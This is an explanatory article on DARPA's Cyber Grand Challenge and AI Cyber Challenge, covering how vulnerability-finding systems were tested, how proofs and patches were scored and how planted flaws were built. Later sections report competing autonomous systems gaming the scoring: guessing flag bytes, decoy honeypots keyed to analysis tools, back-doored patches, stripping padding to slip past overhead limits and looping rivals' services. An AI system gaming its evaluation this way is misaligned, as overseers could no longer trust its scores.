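# DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge and AI Cyber Challenge: how autonomous hacking systems were tested

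## The two competitions and the terms they use

The Cyber Grand Challenge (CGC) and the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) were prize competitions for systems that find and repair software security flaws without human intervention. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran CGC from 2014 to 2016. It ran AIxCC from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, a sister agency for health research. Each contest ended with seven finalists. In the 2016 final, the systems attacked one another's programs, while in 2025 they worked separately on the same open-source code and had to show only that a flaw could crash a program.

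### Why DARPA ran contests

DARPA pays for risky technology that may matter to national security. Arati Prabhakar, its director in 2016, said it was founded to prevent technological surprise (DARPA, 2016). Prizes are one of several ways it spends money, and DARPA (2013) described CGC as a successor to its earlier Grand Challenges for self-driving vehicles. Mike Walker, the programme manager who launched CGC, said DARPA chose a contest because nobody knew the best approach in advance and a contest lets many be tried at once (DARPA, 2015). A contest also spreads the cost, since most CGC teams funded themselves. DARPA ran CGC under a federal statute on prize competitions, which it cited in its *Announcement of Competition under the America COMPETES Act* (2013).

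Both competitions addressed the problem that programs contain mistakes that let outsiders in, and the few people who can find and fix them work slowly. According to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Rules* (2014), a skilled analyst often needs weeks or months for a single flaw. The agency's favourite example was Heartbleed, a flaw that went unnoticed in many of the world's computer systems for nearly two and a half years. By the time anyone found it in 2014, it had exposed an estimated half million secure servers.

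The average time the process takes is harder to establish. In 2013 Walker said that the time to patch a newly discovered flaw was measured in days. Three years later DARPA cited unnamed analysts who put the average time before a flaw is discovered and repaired at ten months. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Seeks Automation Revolution in Computer Security* (2016) gives a figure of up to a year or more from first detection. These figures count from different starting points, and all of them come from publicity for the contest. When AIxCC ended, a later director, Stephen Winchell, still described the usual methods as slow, expensive and dependent on a limited workforce, in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

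### Finding, proving, exploiting and patching

A mail server might set aside 64 bytes of memory for the sender's name and never check how long the name is. *Finding* the flaw means noticing that the check is missing. A person or a machine can do that by reading the code, but may be wrong, because another part of the program may already shorten long names. *Proving* the flaw means producing a message, perhaps with a 200-byte name, that makes the server fail every time it arrives. *Exploiting* it is harder, because the attacker has to choose those 200 bytes so that the server leaks secrets from its memory or runs the attacker's instructions instead of just crashing. *Patching* it means changing the program so that the long name does no harm and ordinary mail still gets through.

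A *cyber reasoning system* is a machine that finds, proves and patches flaws without human help. Every entrant in both competitions was one, including Mayhem, the 2016 winner. The system proves a flaw with a *proof of vulnerability*, an input or program that triggers the flaw in a way the referee can reproduce, such as the message with the 200-byte name.

Most of the flaws in the two contests were *planted vulnerabilities*, which the organisers put into a program on purpose (AIxCC also calls them synthetic). For example, they could plant one in a mail server by deleting a length check. A *zero-day* is a real flaw that the software's maintainers did not know about when someone found it. In the AIxCC semifinal, a competing system found one in SQLite, a widely used database program in which the organisers had planted flaws for the systems to find.

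Both contests featured two older techniques for producing proofs. *Fuzzing* means running a program on many generated inputs, such as millions of scrambled messages sent to the mail server, to see which ones make it fail. *Symbolic execution* treats the input as an unknown and solves for values that drive the program down a chosen path. If the server reaches its faulty code only when a message begins with a particular four-byte number, blind guessing could take billions of attempts, but a solver can work out the number from the comparison in the program's code. *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge*, a podcast from ForAllSecure, the company that built Mayhem, describes fuzzing as guessing quickly and symbolic execution as solving the equation.

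### The Cyber Grand Challenge, 2014 to 2016

DARPA based CGC on *capture the flag*, a hacking contest in which teams score by breaking into rivals' programs and defending their own. In a typical game, each team runs an identical copy of unfamiliar software, and a team that breaks into another's copy captures a "flag". The longest-running annual game takes place at DEF CON, a hacking convention in Las Vegas. Legitimate Business Syndicate, which organised the DEF CON game at the time, described CGC in *What is Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) as capture the flag for autonomous computers.

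On 3 June 2014 DARPA opened the contest and released DECREE, an operating system made for it. Thirty-five teams had registered by then (DARPA, *Cyber Grand Challenge Announces 1st Group of Teams*, 2014), and the total eventually reached 104. Seven of them had DARPA funding. After two practice events, 28 teams took part in the qualifying event of 3 June 2015, where their machines had 24 hours to work on 131 programs. DARPA put the usual load for human experts at about ten programs in 48 hours. Seven teams advanced to the final, and each received $750,000 to prepare for it.

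The unit of play was the *challenge set*, a network service made of one or more programs specially written with planted flaws. The imaginary mail server could be one. The machines received these services as compiled programs, without the source code that a human programmer would normally edit, so they repaired the compiled programs directly. A *replacement binary* was the patched program that a team fielded in place of the original, such as the mail server with a length check added to its machine code.

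Under a rule called *consensus evaluation*, teams could download and inspect a rival's patched programs before those programs ran. For example, Xandra, another finalist, could examine Mayhem's repaired mail server one round before it went into use and search for a flaw that the repair had missed. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge Corpus*, the rule was meant to encourage defences that work even when the opponent has studied them.

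The final took place at the Paris hotel in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Accounts of its length differ. The day after the event, DARPA wrote that it had lasted more than eight hours, but *CGC*, the agency's summary page, gives nearly twelve. MIT Lincoln Laboratory took start and end times from the event log that are about nine and a quarter hours apart. This figure is probably the most reliable, since 96 rounds of at least five minutes each add up to at least eight hours, not counting pauses.

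Mayhem won $2 million for ForAllSecure, a Pittsburgh company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University. Xandra, built by a team from the firm GrammaTech and the University of Virginia, won $1 million. Mechanical Phish took third place and $750,000. It was built by Shellphish, a hacking team that began at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The judges did not confirm third place until 7 August.

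### The AI Cyber Challenge, 2023 to 2025

Seven years later, DARPA wanted to know whether large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, could help secure real software, since they can read and write program code. Perri Adams, a DARPA programme manager, announced AIxCC on 9 August 2023 at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. Infosecurity Magazine's *DARPA Challenges AI Pros* reported the news as a surprise. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to supply technology and expertise. The competition targeted open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, because so much infrastructure runs on it. DARPA (2025) gave hospitals, power plants and highways as examples.

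DARPA (2023) planned for up to 20 teams in the contest's semifinal and up to five in the final, but 42 teams qualified for the semifinal (Georgia Tech, 2024) and seven advanced to the final. DARPA (2024) counted nearly 40 systems in the semifinal, so a few teams may never have submitted one. The organisers tested the systems in August 2024 on altered versions of five well-known projects, including the Linux kernel and the web server Nginx. Each finalist received $2 million on condition that it later publish its system as open-source software. Prizes across the whole programme totalled $29.5 million.

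Some competitors took part in both competitions. Shellphish reached both finals. Trail of Bits and SIFT, two companies that DARPA had funded for CGC, missed the 2016 final but reached the 2025 final, where SIFT competed under the team name Lacrosse. GrammaTech reached the 2016 final but not the 2025 final, although it had won a place on AIxCC's small business track.

After three unscored rehearsals, the scored round opened on 26 June 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), the fullest study of the competition, gives its length as about 143 hours. Several of the study's authors come from institutions that fielded finalists. DARPA announced the results on 8 August 2025. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won $4 million. Trail of Bits won $3 million, and Theori, a team of AI researchers and security professionals from the United States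 and South Korea, won $1.5 million. A further $1.4 million was available to finalists for using the technology in critical infrastructure. They had to demonstrate actual deployment to receive it, according to The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025*.

A *challenge project* is one version of a real open-source project given to the systems to analyse, for instance the data-transfer tool curl with a proposed change that introduces a vulnerability. Several challenge projects could be based on the same software, and five were based on curl.

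Projects of this size are hard to test as a whole, so the organisers relied on harnesses in the style of OSS-Fuzz, an existing testing service for open-source software. A *harness* is a small program that feeds test inputs to one part of a larger project. For example, a harness for an image library passes any block of bytes to the decoder as if it were a picture. A *sanitizer* is a checking tool built into a test version of a program, and it stops the program when it does something unsafe. A sanitizer would halt the mail server as soon as it wrote a 65th byte into its 64-byte space, when it might otherwise keep running for some time with damaged memory and no sign of trouble.

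DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) defines the remaining terms, which concern what the systems submitted. A *SARIF report* is a warning in a standard format from a static code checker (a tool that examines code without running it). It might flag an overflow at line 210 of the mail server's code, and the system has to decide whether the warning is right. A *bundle* is a submission stating which proof, patch and SARIF report concern the same flaw. In the mail server example, a correct bundle would link the 200-byte name, the new length check and the warning about line 210. The *accuracy multiplier* reduces a system's score on a challenge when many of its submissions are wrong. If half of them are wrong, the system keeps about 94% of its points for that challenge, but the penalty grows quickly as accuracy falls further.

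### The two contests compared

| | Cyber Grand Challenge | AI Cyber Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers | DARPA, alongside DEF CON | DARPA and ARPA-H, with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, the Linux Foundation, its Open Source Security Foundation, Black Hat and DEF CON |
| Entrants | 104 registered, 28 in the qualifier, 7 in the final | 42 in the semifinal, 7 in the final |
| Target | Small network services written for the contest, in compiled form | Real open-source projects, most with planted flaws, as source code |
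| Language | C and C++ before compilation | C and Java |
| Attack on rivals | Yes | No |
| Length of final | About 9¼ hours | About 143 hours |
| Budget per finalist | $750,000 to prepare | $2 million semifinal prize; $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language-model credits for the scored round |
| Tools allowed | Any automatic analysis, on a closed network; no special hardware or operating system on the defended host | Any automatic analysis, approved commercial language models and pre-approved models of the team's own; restricted internet access |
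| Prizes in final | $2 million, $1 million, $750,000 | $4 million, $3 million, $1.5 million |
| Winners, in order | Mayhem (ForAllSecure), Xandra (TECHx), Mechanical Phish (Shellphish) | Team Atlanta, Trail of Bits, Theori |
| Other finalists | Rubeus (Deep Red), Galactica (CodeJitsu), Jima (CSDS), Crspy (disekt) | all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain, Shellphish, 42-b3yond-6ug, Lacrosse |

The main difference is in the row on attacks. In the 2016 final, a machine gained points by exploiting the programs its rivals were running. Its proof had to either crash the program with the processor's next-instruction address and one other register set to values agreed with the referee at that moment, or read four bytes from a protected region of memory. Either is a large part of a working break-in, and a crash alone did not count. In this format, teams upload their proofs to the scoring system instead of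 launching the attacks themselves, as Legitimate Business Syndicate (2016) explained to human players who were about to adopt it. When a proof worked against a rival's program, the rival lost points.

For the 2025 final, DARPA defined a vulnerability as a flaw that allows a crash reachable through a harness. A system could prove a vulnerability by reproducing the crash and did not have to take control of the program. This is close to the standard of CGC's 2015 qualifier, where crashing a program with a memory fault or similar error was also enough. DARPA said the scoring should serve the maintainers and contributors of open-source projects, and this standard suits them because they can start work on a repair once they have a reproducible crash.

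The 2025 systems could lower each other's scores in one indirect way. The organisers checked every patch against proofs from all seven teams, so an input from one system could expose a weak patch from another. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), published just before the results, pointed out that this could lower the accuracy multiplier of the system that wrote the patch.

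## Building the software that the machines attack and defend

The organisers of such a contest must first decide whether the machines will work on invented or real software. With invented software, the organisers know where every planted flaw is and roughly how hard it is, and they can keep the attacks inside a system that nobody relies on. The contest is also fair, because no competitor has seen the code before. But a machine may do well on invented programs and still fail on software that people use. Real software avoids this problem, but it is much larger, every project has its own way of turning source code into a working program, and it may contain flaws that the organisers don't know about. Its code is also public, so competitors may have already seen it, and the language models they use may have been trained on it.

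DARPA used invented programs for the Cyber Grand Challenge (CGC) final in 2016 and real ones for the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) final in 2025. In *House Rules* (2018), CGC organisers Price, Zhivich and colleagues described their task as building an arena that was realistic enough but also separate and protected. They tried to make the contest relevant through its scoring, which copied pressures that security products face, such as the need to avoid slowing a service down. For AIxCC, DARPA sought that relevance in the choice of software. Its draft rules for the semifinal, *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Request for Comments (RFC)* (2023), set the goal of systems that could assess software on the scale of real applications.

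### DECREE

DECREE, short for DARPA Experimental Cyber Research Evaluation Environment, was a stripped-down layer on top of 32-bit Linux. Programs must go through the operating system to use the network, the disk or more memory, and each kind of request is called a *system call*. Linux has several hundred system calls, but DECREE had only seven. DARPA's *CGCABI*, a reference page for programmers, lists them by name and number.

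| System call | What it does |
|---|---|
| `_terminate` | Ends the program |
| `transmit` | Sends bytes from the program's memory over a connection |
| `receive` | Reads bytes that arrive over a connection into memory |
| `fdwait` | Waits until a connection is ready to send or receive |
| `allocate` | Obtains more memory |
| `deallocate` | Gives memory back |
| `random` | Supplies random bytes |

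DARPA wanted as few system calls as possible, but enough for authors to write programs that resembled real network services and contained memory-corruption flaws. No call opened a file, started a second program or made a new network connection. A program could exchange data only over connections that the contest's own tools had opened for it, according to *What is DECREE?* (2016), Legitimate Business Syndicate's introduction for human players.

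The small set of calls also made programs repeatable. LegitBS compared a DECREE program to a mathematical function because, with the same starting conditions and input, it runs the same instructions, accesses the same memory and gives the same output every time. This is true even of programs that call `random`, because the organisers could start its generator from the same seed. A referee who replays an attack should therefore get the same result as the attacker. An ordinary server is less predictable because its behaviour can depend on the clock, files or the timing of parallel tasks.

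The design also kept attacks inside the contest. DECREE programs used their own file format, the CGC Executable Format, so ordinary operating systems do not recognise them as programs. Attacks needed a DECREE service as a target, and those services were invented for the contest and ran nowhere else. Even a machine that took complete control of a service could make it do only the seven things in the table, so it could not read a disk or spread to another computer. However, the techniques that find a missing length check in a DECREE program also work on ordinary programs.

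DARPA had to actively protect the boundary between DECREE and the Linux kernel beneath it. In its *Cyber Grand Challenge Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2016), the agency reserved the right to change the kernel up to and during the final to counter any threat, including Rowhammer, a technique that corrupts memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. It also had contingency plans for a kernel crash caused by a machine's hostile input.

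Because of this isolation, teams had to build or convert their tools for a system with little other use. DECREE had no threads, no shared memory and no standard C library, and most existing analysis tools did not work on it, according to *cb multios*, a public collection of the challenge programs. But the tools could be simpler. Symbolic execution, for instance, has to model the effect of every system call, and DECREE had only seven.

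DECREE was also easier to attack than a current Linux server. According to DARPA, the stack, where a program keeps temporary data, always began at the same address, and the processor would run instructions stored there. Ordinary systems normally make break-ins harder by shuffling addresses and blocking code on the stack from running. A working exploit from 2016 is weaker evidence of skill than one that works against an up-to-date server, unless the rival's patch had added such defences.

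### Writing the 2016 challenge sets

Contractors wrote the challenge sets, following the instructions in DARPA's *Submitting a Challenge Binary*. Each author chose a task for the service, such as transferring files or logging in to a remote computer, but could not use a real-world protocol (the agreed sequence of messages between a client and a server). The imaginary mail server, for example, would have needed a new protocol for sending mail. As a result, no competing machine could be programmed with the protocols in advance.

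Every service had to contain at least one hidden flaw that an outsider could reach over the network, preferably a traditional memory-corruption flaw like the missing length check. The difficulty had to be chosen carefully, because a program that every machine or no machine can solve does not separate the competitors. DARPA asked for a collection that ranged from challenging to beyond the state of the art. Authors rated each flaw as easy, medium or hard to find, to prove and to fix.

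DARPA told the authors to make the final harder than the qualifier. One team's machine had struggled in the qualifier with services that required a correct response to a fresh random number. When the team asked whether the final would include such services, DARPA said it would.

DARPA also wanted authors to recreate known kinds of flaw that are interesting to analyse, and to match each one to an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software mistakes. An author could, for example, rebuild the mistake behind Heartbleed in an invented service. In Heartbleed, a server did not check a client's statement of how much data the client had sent, and returned neighbouring memory along with that data. Such a recreation tests whether a machine could have found a flaw like the original, without giving it a chance to look up the answer.

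A machine could prove a flaw by reading the *flag page*, a protected region of memory holding 4,096 random bytes that DECREE placed at a fixed address in every service and renewed for every connection. A rival might have tried to defend itself by scrambling the page, so DARPA encouraged the programmers who wrote the services to make the bytes part of each service's normal work, for instance as login details or the layout of a maze in a game. A patch that tampered with the bytes would then break the service.

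Along with the service, an author had to deliver a *reference proof* for each flaw, an attack that showed the flaw was exploitable. Numbered markers in the source code let DARPA build a second version of the program with the flaws repaired. DARPA's *Scoring a Challenge Binary Set* calls the original version the "unpatched" reference set and the repaired version the "patched" reference set. The machines received only the unpatched set.

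The author also wrote a generator of *service polls*, which are scripted sessions of a legitimate user together with the correct answers. The generator had to produce at least a million different polls. DARPA ruled out handwritten tests for the final because competitors would see each poll as it went into use, and a machine could have fielded a replacement service that handled only a small fixed set of sessions. Authors could not get the correct answers by running the service itself and had to write the logic for computing them separately. They could also hold back the tests of some features until later in the final.

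DARPA limited code reuse to keep the programs new. Contractors could not share code with one another, and each could reuse only general library functions across its own programs. Those libraries also had to be new to the competitors. Authors could not make a program more obscure with handwritten machine instructions, so the difficulty had to come from the program's logic.

DARPA then tested each set. The reference proofs had to succeed against the vulnerable version and fail against the repaired one, and both versions had to pass the polls. DARPA also looked for reused code and tried existing analysis tools on the program. The software had no other purpose, but building it this way gave the organisers a known attack, a known repair and an automatic test for every planted flaw.

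### Adapting open-source projects for 2025

In 2025 the organisers could start from finished software, and much of their work was making different projects behave alike. For the semifinal, DARPA planned to give each project its own build process and environment behind a common interface, and chose the Linux kernel as the first example. According to Zhang and colleagues, adapting each repository (a project's store of code) separately took significant engineering, even though the semifinal had only five projects. For the final, the organisers used projects from OSS-Fuzz, which already come with build instructions and harnesses in a common style.

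A competing system could then use the same commands to build any project, select a sanitizer and feed an input to a harness. The organisers picked software that matters to critical infrastructure or health care, and added projects to OSS-Fuzz if it did not yet cover them. Some irregularities remained. The PDF library PDFBox, for example, came with its own copy of Jazzer, a fuzzing tool for Java. That copy overrode the one that competing systems had installed and disrupted their start-up.

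The scored round had 48 challenge projects from 24 repositories, 14 in C and 10 in Java. The smallest, libexif, which reads the data that cameras store in photographs, has about 16,000 lines of code. The largest, the network analyser Wireshark, has 4.9 million, and its compiled harnesses put a heavy load on the systems' disks. Several repositories had a single harness, while nDPI, a library that identifies network traffic, had 55.

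These projects contained 63 known vulnerabilities of 34 CWE types, 40 in C code and 23 in Java. Nearly all were planted, but Zhang and colleagues also count a few real ones that were discovered while the organisers were preparing the challenges. In 2016 the challenge writers had concentrated on memory corruption, but the 2025 flaws also include path traversal, in which a crafted file name reaches files outside the permitted folder, and command injection, in which the program runs part of its input as a command.

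DARPA promised planted vulnerabilities that would mimic real-world issues, but some did so only loosely. Zhang and colleagues found backdoors labeled "flag" in curl, the Linux system manager systemd and the Java library Commons Compress. Fixing them required only deleting the backdoor code. These flaws resemble capture-the-flag puzzles more than programmers' mistakes, so using real software did not guarantee realistic flaws.

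Five more challenge projects had no harnesses and earned no points. They were based on OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, and on the smaller projects FreeRTOS, lwIP, jt808 and SMS4J. Since DARPA defined a vulnerability as a crash reachable through a harness, the referee had no agreed way to test an input against them. DARPA treated these challenges as voluntary research into whether systems could build their own harnesses. It set aside no extra budget for them and never ran them alongside scored challenges. The final's scores therefore don't show how well the systems handle software without a harness. Much software has none, and somebody has to write one before a system that depends on harnesses can start work.

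### Full scans and delta scans

The challenges came in two forms. In a *full scan*, as when developers publish a new release, the system searched all the code for flaws. In a *delta scan*, as when developers accept a proposed change, the system received the code and the change, and had to find flaws that the change introduced or exposed. The final had 16 full scans with 33 of the known vulnerabilities and 32 delta scans with the other 30.

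One full scan covered shadowsocks-libev, an internet proxy program of about 19,000 lines. The program contained five overflows in one long function that reads JSON, a common text-based data format. The overflows differed only in their line numbers. The organisers' notes indicate that they wanted this challenge to test patching and the ability to tell similar flaws apart. They did not intend the flaws to be hard to find.

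For delta scans, DARPA gave the example of a configuration change that enables existing code that previously could not run. Any flaw in that code counts, even though it predates the change, because the change lets an attacker reach it. A system that read only the changed lines would miss the flaw.

Eight challenges had no planted vulnerabilities and were included only so that systems could look for zero-days. Zhang and colleagues appear to count only delta scans here, because their list of projects also shows seven full scans with no known vulnerability, including the scored scan of OpenSSL. Empty challenges resemble daily use, since most changes to real software contain no serious flaw. However, a system could in principle have guessed from the size of a change whether it held a planted flaw. Changes with a known vulnerability ran from 163 to 1,407 lines, while those without one ran from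 about 3,200 lines to more than a million.

### Safeguards against known answers

The organisers wrote most of the flaws by hand, taking ideas from publicly known ones. Language models learn from internet text that includes source code, bug reports and published repairs, so if the organisers had put old flaws back into the projects, a model might have recalled the answer without doing any analysis. DARPA also kept the choice of projects secret until the round began, and some projects contained features that the public versions lack.

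The original code of real software such as curl is public, so anyone could compare it with the contest version and search for the planted flaw only in what the organisers had changed. This shortcut was not available in 2016. DARPA banned the comparison, along with attempts to recognise the organisers' code by its style, and warned that either would probably lead to disqualification. The ban matters most for full scans, because in a delta scan the system receives the suspect change anyway.

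DARPA also prohibited custom models that worked as lookup tables, pairing projects with vulnerabilities so that a system could submit the stored answers until one scored. Teams had to get any model they had trained themselves approved at least seven days before the round. They also had to give the organisers the training data and everything else needed to reproduce the model, which made a lookup table harder to hide.

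These rules cover only what teams do on purpose. A commercial model may have been trained on curl's public code, and it might flag a line that differs from that code without being asked to compare versions. When Zhang and colleagues re-tested the challenges after the contest, they used a model whose training data ended in October 2024, before the final. That cutoff keeps the planted flaws out of the training data, but not the public code around them. The 2016 contest did not have this problem because its programs had no public original.

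## Checking a reported flaw and a proposed patch

Both contests produced more submissions than people could judge by hand, so software had to judge them. A successful attack proves that a flaw exists, so the software only has to repeat the attack and check for an agreed sign of success. Patches are harder to check because a patched program that resists a hundred attacks may still be vulnerable to the next one. It may also resist every attack only because it no longer does anything useful.

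### Proofs in 2016

In the CGC qualifier, a proof was a text file describing an input that crashed the program. In the final, a proof was a complete program that attacked a rival's service over the network. It could succeed in two ways, which Price and colleagues describe as substitutes for two kinds of real attack.

A *Type 1* proof represented taking remote control of a service. Suppose the 200-byte name overwrites the address the imaginary mail server returns to after copying it. If the name is the letter A repeated 200 times, the processor jumps to a meaningless address and the server crashes. The crash reveals a flaw but doesn't show that the attacker can control the server. For a Type 1 proof, the attacking program first agreed on two values with the referee. It then had to crash the service with one value in the *instruction pointer*, which holds the address of the next instruction,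 and the other in a general-purpose register, which holds ordinary data. An attacker who can send the processor to an agreed address can probably send it to harmful instructions too.

A *Type 2* proof showed that an attacker could use a flaw to steal secret data, as with Heartbleed. The attacking program had to obtain four consecutive bytes from the flag page, the protected region of random data in every service.

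Neither type of proof required a complete break-in. A Type 1 proof could stop before the attacker had run any code, and on an ordinary server the attacker would still have to get past the usual defences. DECREE's defences were weaker, so the remaining step was small, and one finalist's proofs did run instructions inside rivals' services. In a Type 2 proof, the attacker knew the secret's address in advance, whereas a real attacker would usually have to find it.

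A machine could also guess the four bytes. When one team's machine had no working attack, it submitted random guesses, and one was right, so the referee accepted at least one proof that had not exploited any flaw. The page contains 4,093 overlapping four-byte sequences, out of about 4.3 billion possible values, so each guess had roughly a one-in-a-million chance. But a team could launch up to ten proofs per round against each rival's copy of each service.

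### Proofs in 2025

In the AIxCC final, a system submitted the input itself and named the harness and sanitizer to use. The referee ran the harness on the input and accepted the proof if the crash was reproducible. In the semifinal the crash had to come from a sanitizer, but DARPA dropped this condition for the final. It did not award points for crashes caused by a mistake in the harness rather than the project.

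Even this simple standard caused misunderstandings. One flaw in the Linux system manager systemd crashes the program only on the second run. According to Zhang and colleagues, the organisers ran each input 100 times by default, but some systems ran theirs only once and threw away valid proofs. The choice of sanitizer also mattered, because the flaw planted in the video decoder dav1d was an arithmetic overflow, which the common sanitizer for memory errors does not detect. Several teams had included one that does, but only Trail of Bits handled the flaw correctly.

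Some of the Java proofs showed more than a crash. One example accompanying Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) is a program that loads whichever class (a unit of Java code) a web request names. An attacker can abuse this without crashing the program, so the fuzzing tool Jazzer checks for an attempt to load a class called exactly "jaz.Zer". An input that causes this attempt shows that the attacker can choose what the program loads. The class name serves a similar purpose to the agreed register values of 2016.

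| | Type 1 proof, 2016 | Type 2 proof, 2016 | Crash through a harness, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of success | Crash with two agreed values in the processor | Four bytes from the flag page | Reproducible crash |
| What it demonstrates | An outsider can redirect the running service | An outsider can read private memory | Some input makes one part of the project fail |
| What it leaves open | Whether the attack would get past modern defences | Whether the attacker could find a secret at an unknown address | Whether an outsider could deliver that input to the finished program, and do more than crash it |

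The last cell of the table shows the most important difference. In 2016 an attack had to enter through the service's network connection, as a real one would. A harness can skip that route and pass the 200-byte name directly to the function that copies it, even though an earlier part of the mail server rejects any name longer than 60 bytes. The crash would be real, but no outsider could cause it. A maintainer might still want to fix the function in case another part of the program uses it later.

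### Recognising duplicate proofs

A single missing length check can let thousands of different inputs crash a program. This did not matter much in the 2016 final, because the referee recorded only whether a team's proof worked against a particular rival's program in that round. In 2025 the referee had to count separate flaws, so it had to group proofs of the same flaw together.

After the round, DARPA's organisers identified flaws by collecting the proof inputs from all seven teams, adding their own, and treating each group of related inputs as one flaw. To group them, they compared the crashes and used their own repairs of the planted flaws. If the repair for one flaw stops two inputs, both probably depend on that flaw. The organisers had no repair prepared for a zero-day, so they had less evidence for grouping its inputs.

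The competing systems also sorted their proofs before submitting them. Most compared *stack traces*, the chains of function calls that led to the crash, or similar details from the crash report. Theori and all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain also had a language model group the proofs. Lacrosse compared only hashes, short fingerprints of the inputs, so it treated inputs that differed by even one byte as distinct. After its main scheduling computer ran out of memory, its only output was more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. DARPA did not penalise duplicate proofs, so the duplicates did little harm.

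Merging two different flaws was a worse mistake, because a system would then report only one of them. Systems that grouped crashes by function merged the five overflows in shadowsocks-libev, which are all in one function and differ only in their line numbers.

It is debatable whether they were wrong, since a programmer might call this one mistake made five times. Three systems patched overflows in this function that they had no proof for, although two of them needed some proof to start from before they could write a patch. These systems had recognised the pattern and repaired every instance together. The organisers counted five flaws because they grouped the proofs using a separate repair for each line, but they would have counted one if they had used one of these systems' patches.

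Flaws that make a program get stuck are also hard to tell apart. In PDFBox, the Java library for PDF files, one harness exposed four flaws that made the program run too long and two that used up its memory. A crash usually points to a particular line, but when a program runs too long, a timer stops it wherever it is. The reports looked nearly identical, and the systems treated different flaws as one. The easiest flaw to trigger also hid others, because the program kept getting stuck before the fuzzer could reach the code beyond it. According to Zhang and colleagues, no team tried to repair such a flaw temporarily so that the fuzzer could continue.

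A patch can reveal duplicates that the crash reports miss. If a patch written for one proof also stops another, a second patch is probably unnecessary. Four finalists used this overlap to calculate the smallest set of patches that covered all their proofs. *PatchIsland*, a patching system designed to run alongside continuous fuzzing, also removes duplicate crashes and patches.

### Checking patches in 2016

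CGC's organisers checked whether a replacement binary still worked, how much it slowed the service down and whether rivals could break into it. To check that it still worked, they ran service polls, which were scripted sessions imitating a legitimate user, and compared how many the patched program and the original each passed.

For the second, the organisers measured the extra memory, processor time and file size. In the final they added elapsed time, because teams could also filter a service's network traffic, which might delay its replies. Only the largest increase counted, after file size growth was divided by four. The qualifier allowed a 10% increase without penalty, and the final allowed 5%, which was closer to what industry accepts. The organisers also wanted these limits to make machines repair the particular flaw, for example by adding a length check, instead of adding general defences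 to the whole program.

The third check was weaker in the final than in the qualifier. In the qualifier, the organisers tested every patch against their own hidden reference proofs as well as the competitors' proofs. They dropped the reference proofs for the final because they expected patched programs to keep changing, so that a proof written for the original would soon stop working. That left only rivals' attacks, and rivals proved flaws in just 20 of the 82 challenge sets. Patches for the other 62 never faced a successful attack, so the contest did not show whether they worked. Price and colleagues concede that reference proofs might have shown the machines' patching ability better.

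Consensus evaluation gave rivals one round to study each new patch before it ran, which was supposed to make the attacks more demanding. The service was unavailable during that round. Price and colleagues found no case of a team exploiting a flaw that another team had introduced by accident.

They did find flaws that teams had put into their patched programs on purpose. One team added a *honeypot*, a decoy flaw meant to waste attackers' time, to most of its replacement binaries. The decoy was a simple overflow, easy to find and exploit, but the program could reach it only if the processor instruction `cpuid` returned the value it returns in common analysis tools. The contest hardware returned a different value. Several rivals attacked the decoy and failed, so it protected the service without repairing anything.

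Several teams also gave their patches back doors, hidden ways in that only they knew about. Under consensus evaluation, a team could download a rival's patch and field it as its own, and the original author could then use the back door to break in. No team fielded a rival's back-doored patch during the final, so the back doors were never used. The organisers had expected this tactic because some teams had worried earlier about rivals copying their work.

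Teams could also get around the limits on overhead. The services were so small that a single extra page of memory (a fixed-size block) could make a patch look extremely wasteful. To leave more room, the organisers padded every program with an embedded PDF file and a checksum calculation over it, neither of which the service needed. Testing before the final gave teams a chance to discover that they could delete both and use the saved memory and processor time for general defences, which the limits were meant to discourage. Many replacement binaries used less memory or processor time than the originals. Price and colleagues conclude that limits on overhead cannot by themselves enforce targeted repairs in small programs.

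One team found a way to distort its rivals' measurements by leaving a rival's service running an endless loop after a successful attack. All of a team's services shared one computer, so the loop could slow the others and make good patches look bad. The organisers did not measure this effect, but one machine did withdraw some patches that were working perfectly because another of its own services was using too much processor time.

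A few teams used network filters to end any session containing what looked like a reference to the flag page. These filters could block a Type 2 proof, but they didn't fix the flaw.

### Checking patches in 2025

AIxCC teams submitted patches as changes to the C or Java source code. The referee applied each patch separately, built the project and ran the available functional tests, including the project's public tests and others that the organisers had written. A competing system could not always run the tests itself, so it sometimes had to submit a patch without knowing whether it broke something.

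After the deadline, the referee ran the patched program on every proof for the same flaw, from all seven teams and the organisers. For example, one team might overflow the mail server with a long sender's name, while another reaches the same copying code with a long reply address. A patch that checks only the sender's name would stop the first proof but not the second, so it would fail. It could have passed in the semifinal, where the referee tested a patch against a single proof.

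This test resembled the 2015 qualifier, which mixed reference proofs with competitors' proofs. The test was most demanding when several teams had found the flaw in different ways. If only one team found a zero-day, that team's patch had to stop only its own proofs. DARPA did not score a patch's effect on speed or memory, although it considered recognising low overhead separately.

DARPA also dropped a semifinal rule that required a system to supply its own proof of a flaw before its patch could count. Zhang and colleagues explain that the rule disadvantaged systems that were good at patching but poor at discovery. Some flaws are easy to see in the code but hard to trigger. Because the referee had proofs from every team, it no longer needed one from the team that wrote the patch. Theori, all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain and Lacrosse wrote some patches without a proof, so they had no crash to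 test them against. They limited the number of these patches and usually held them back until later in the challenge.

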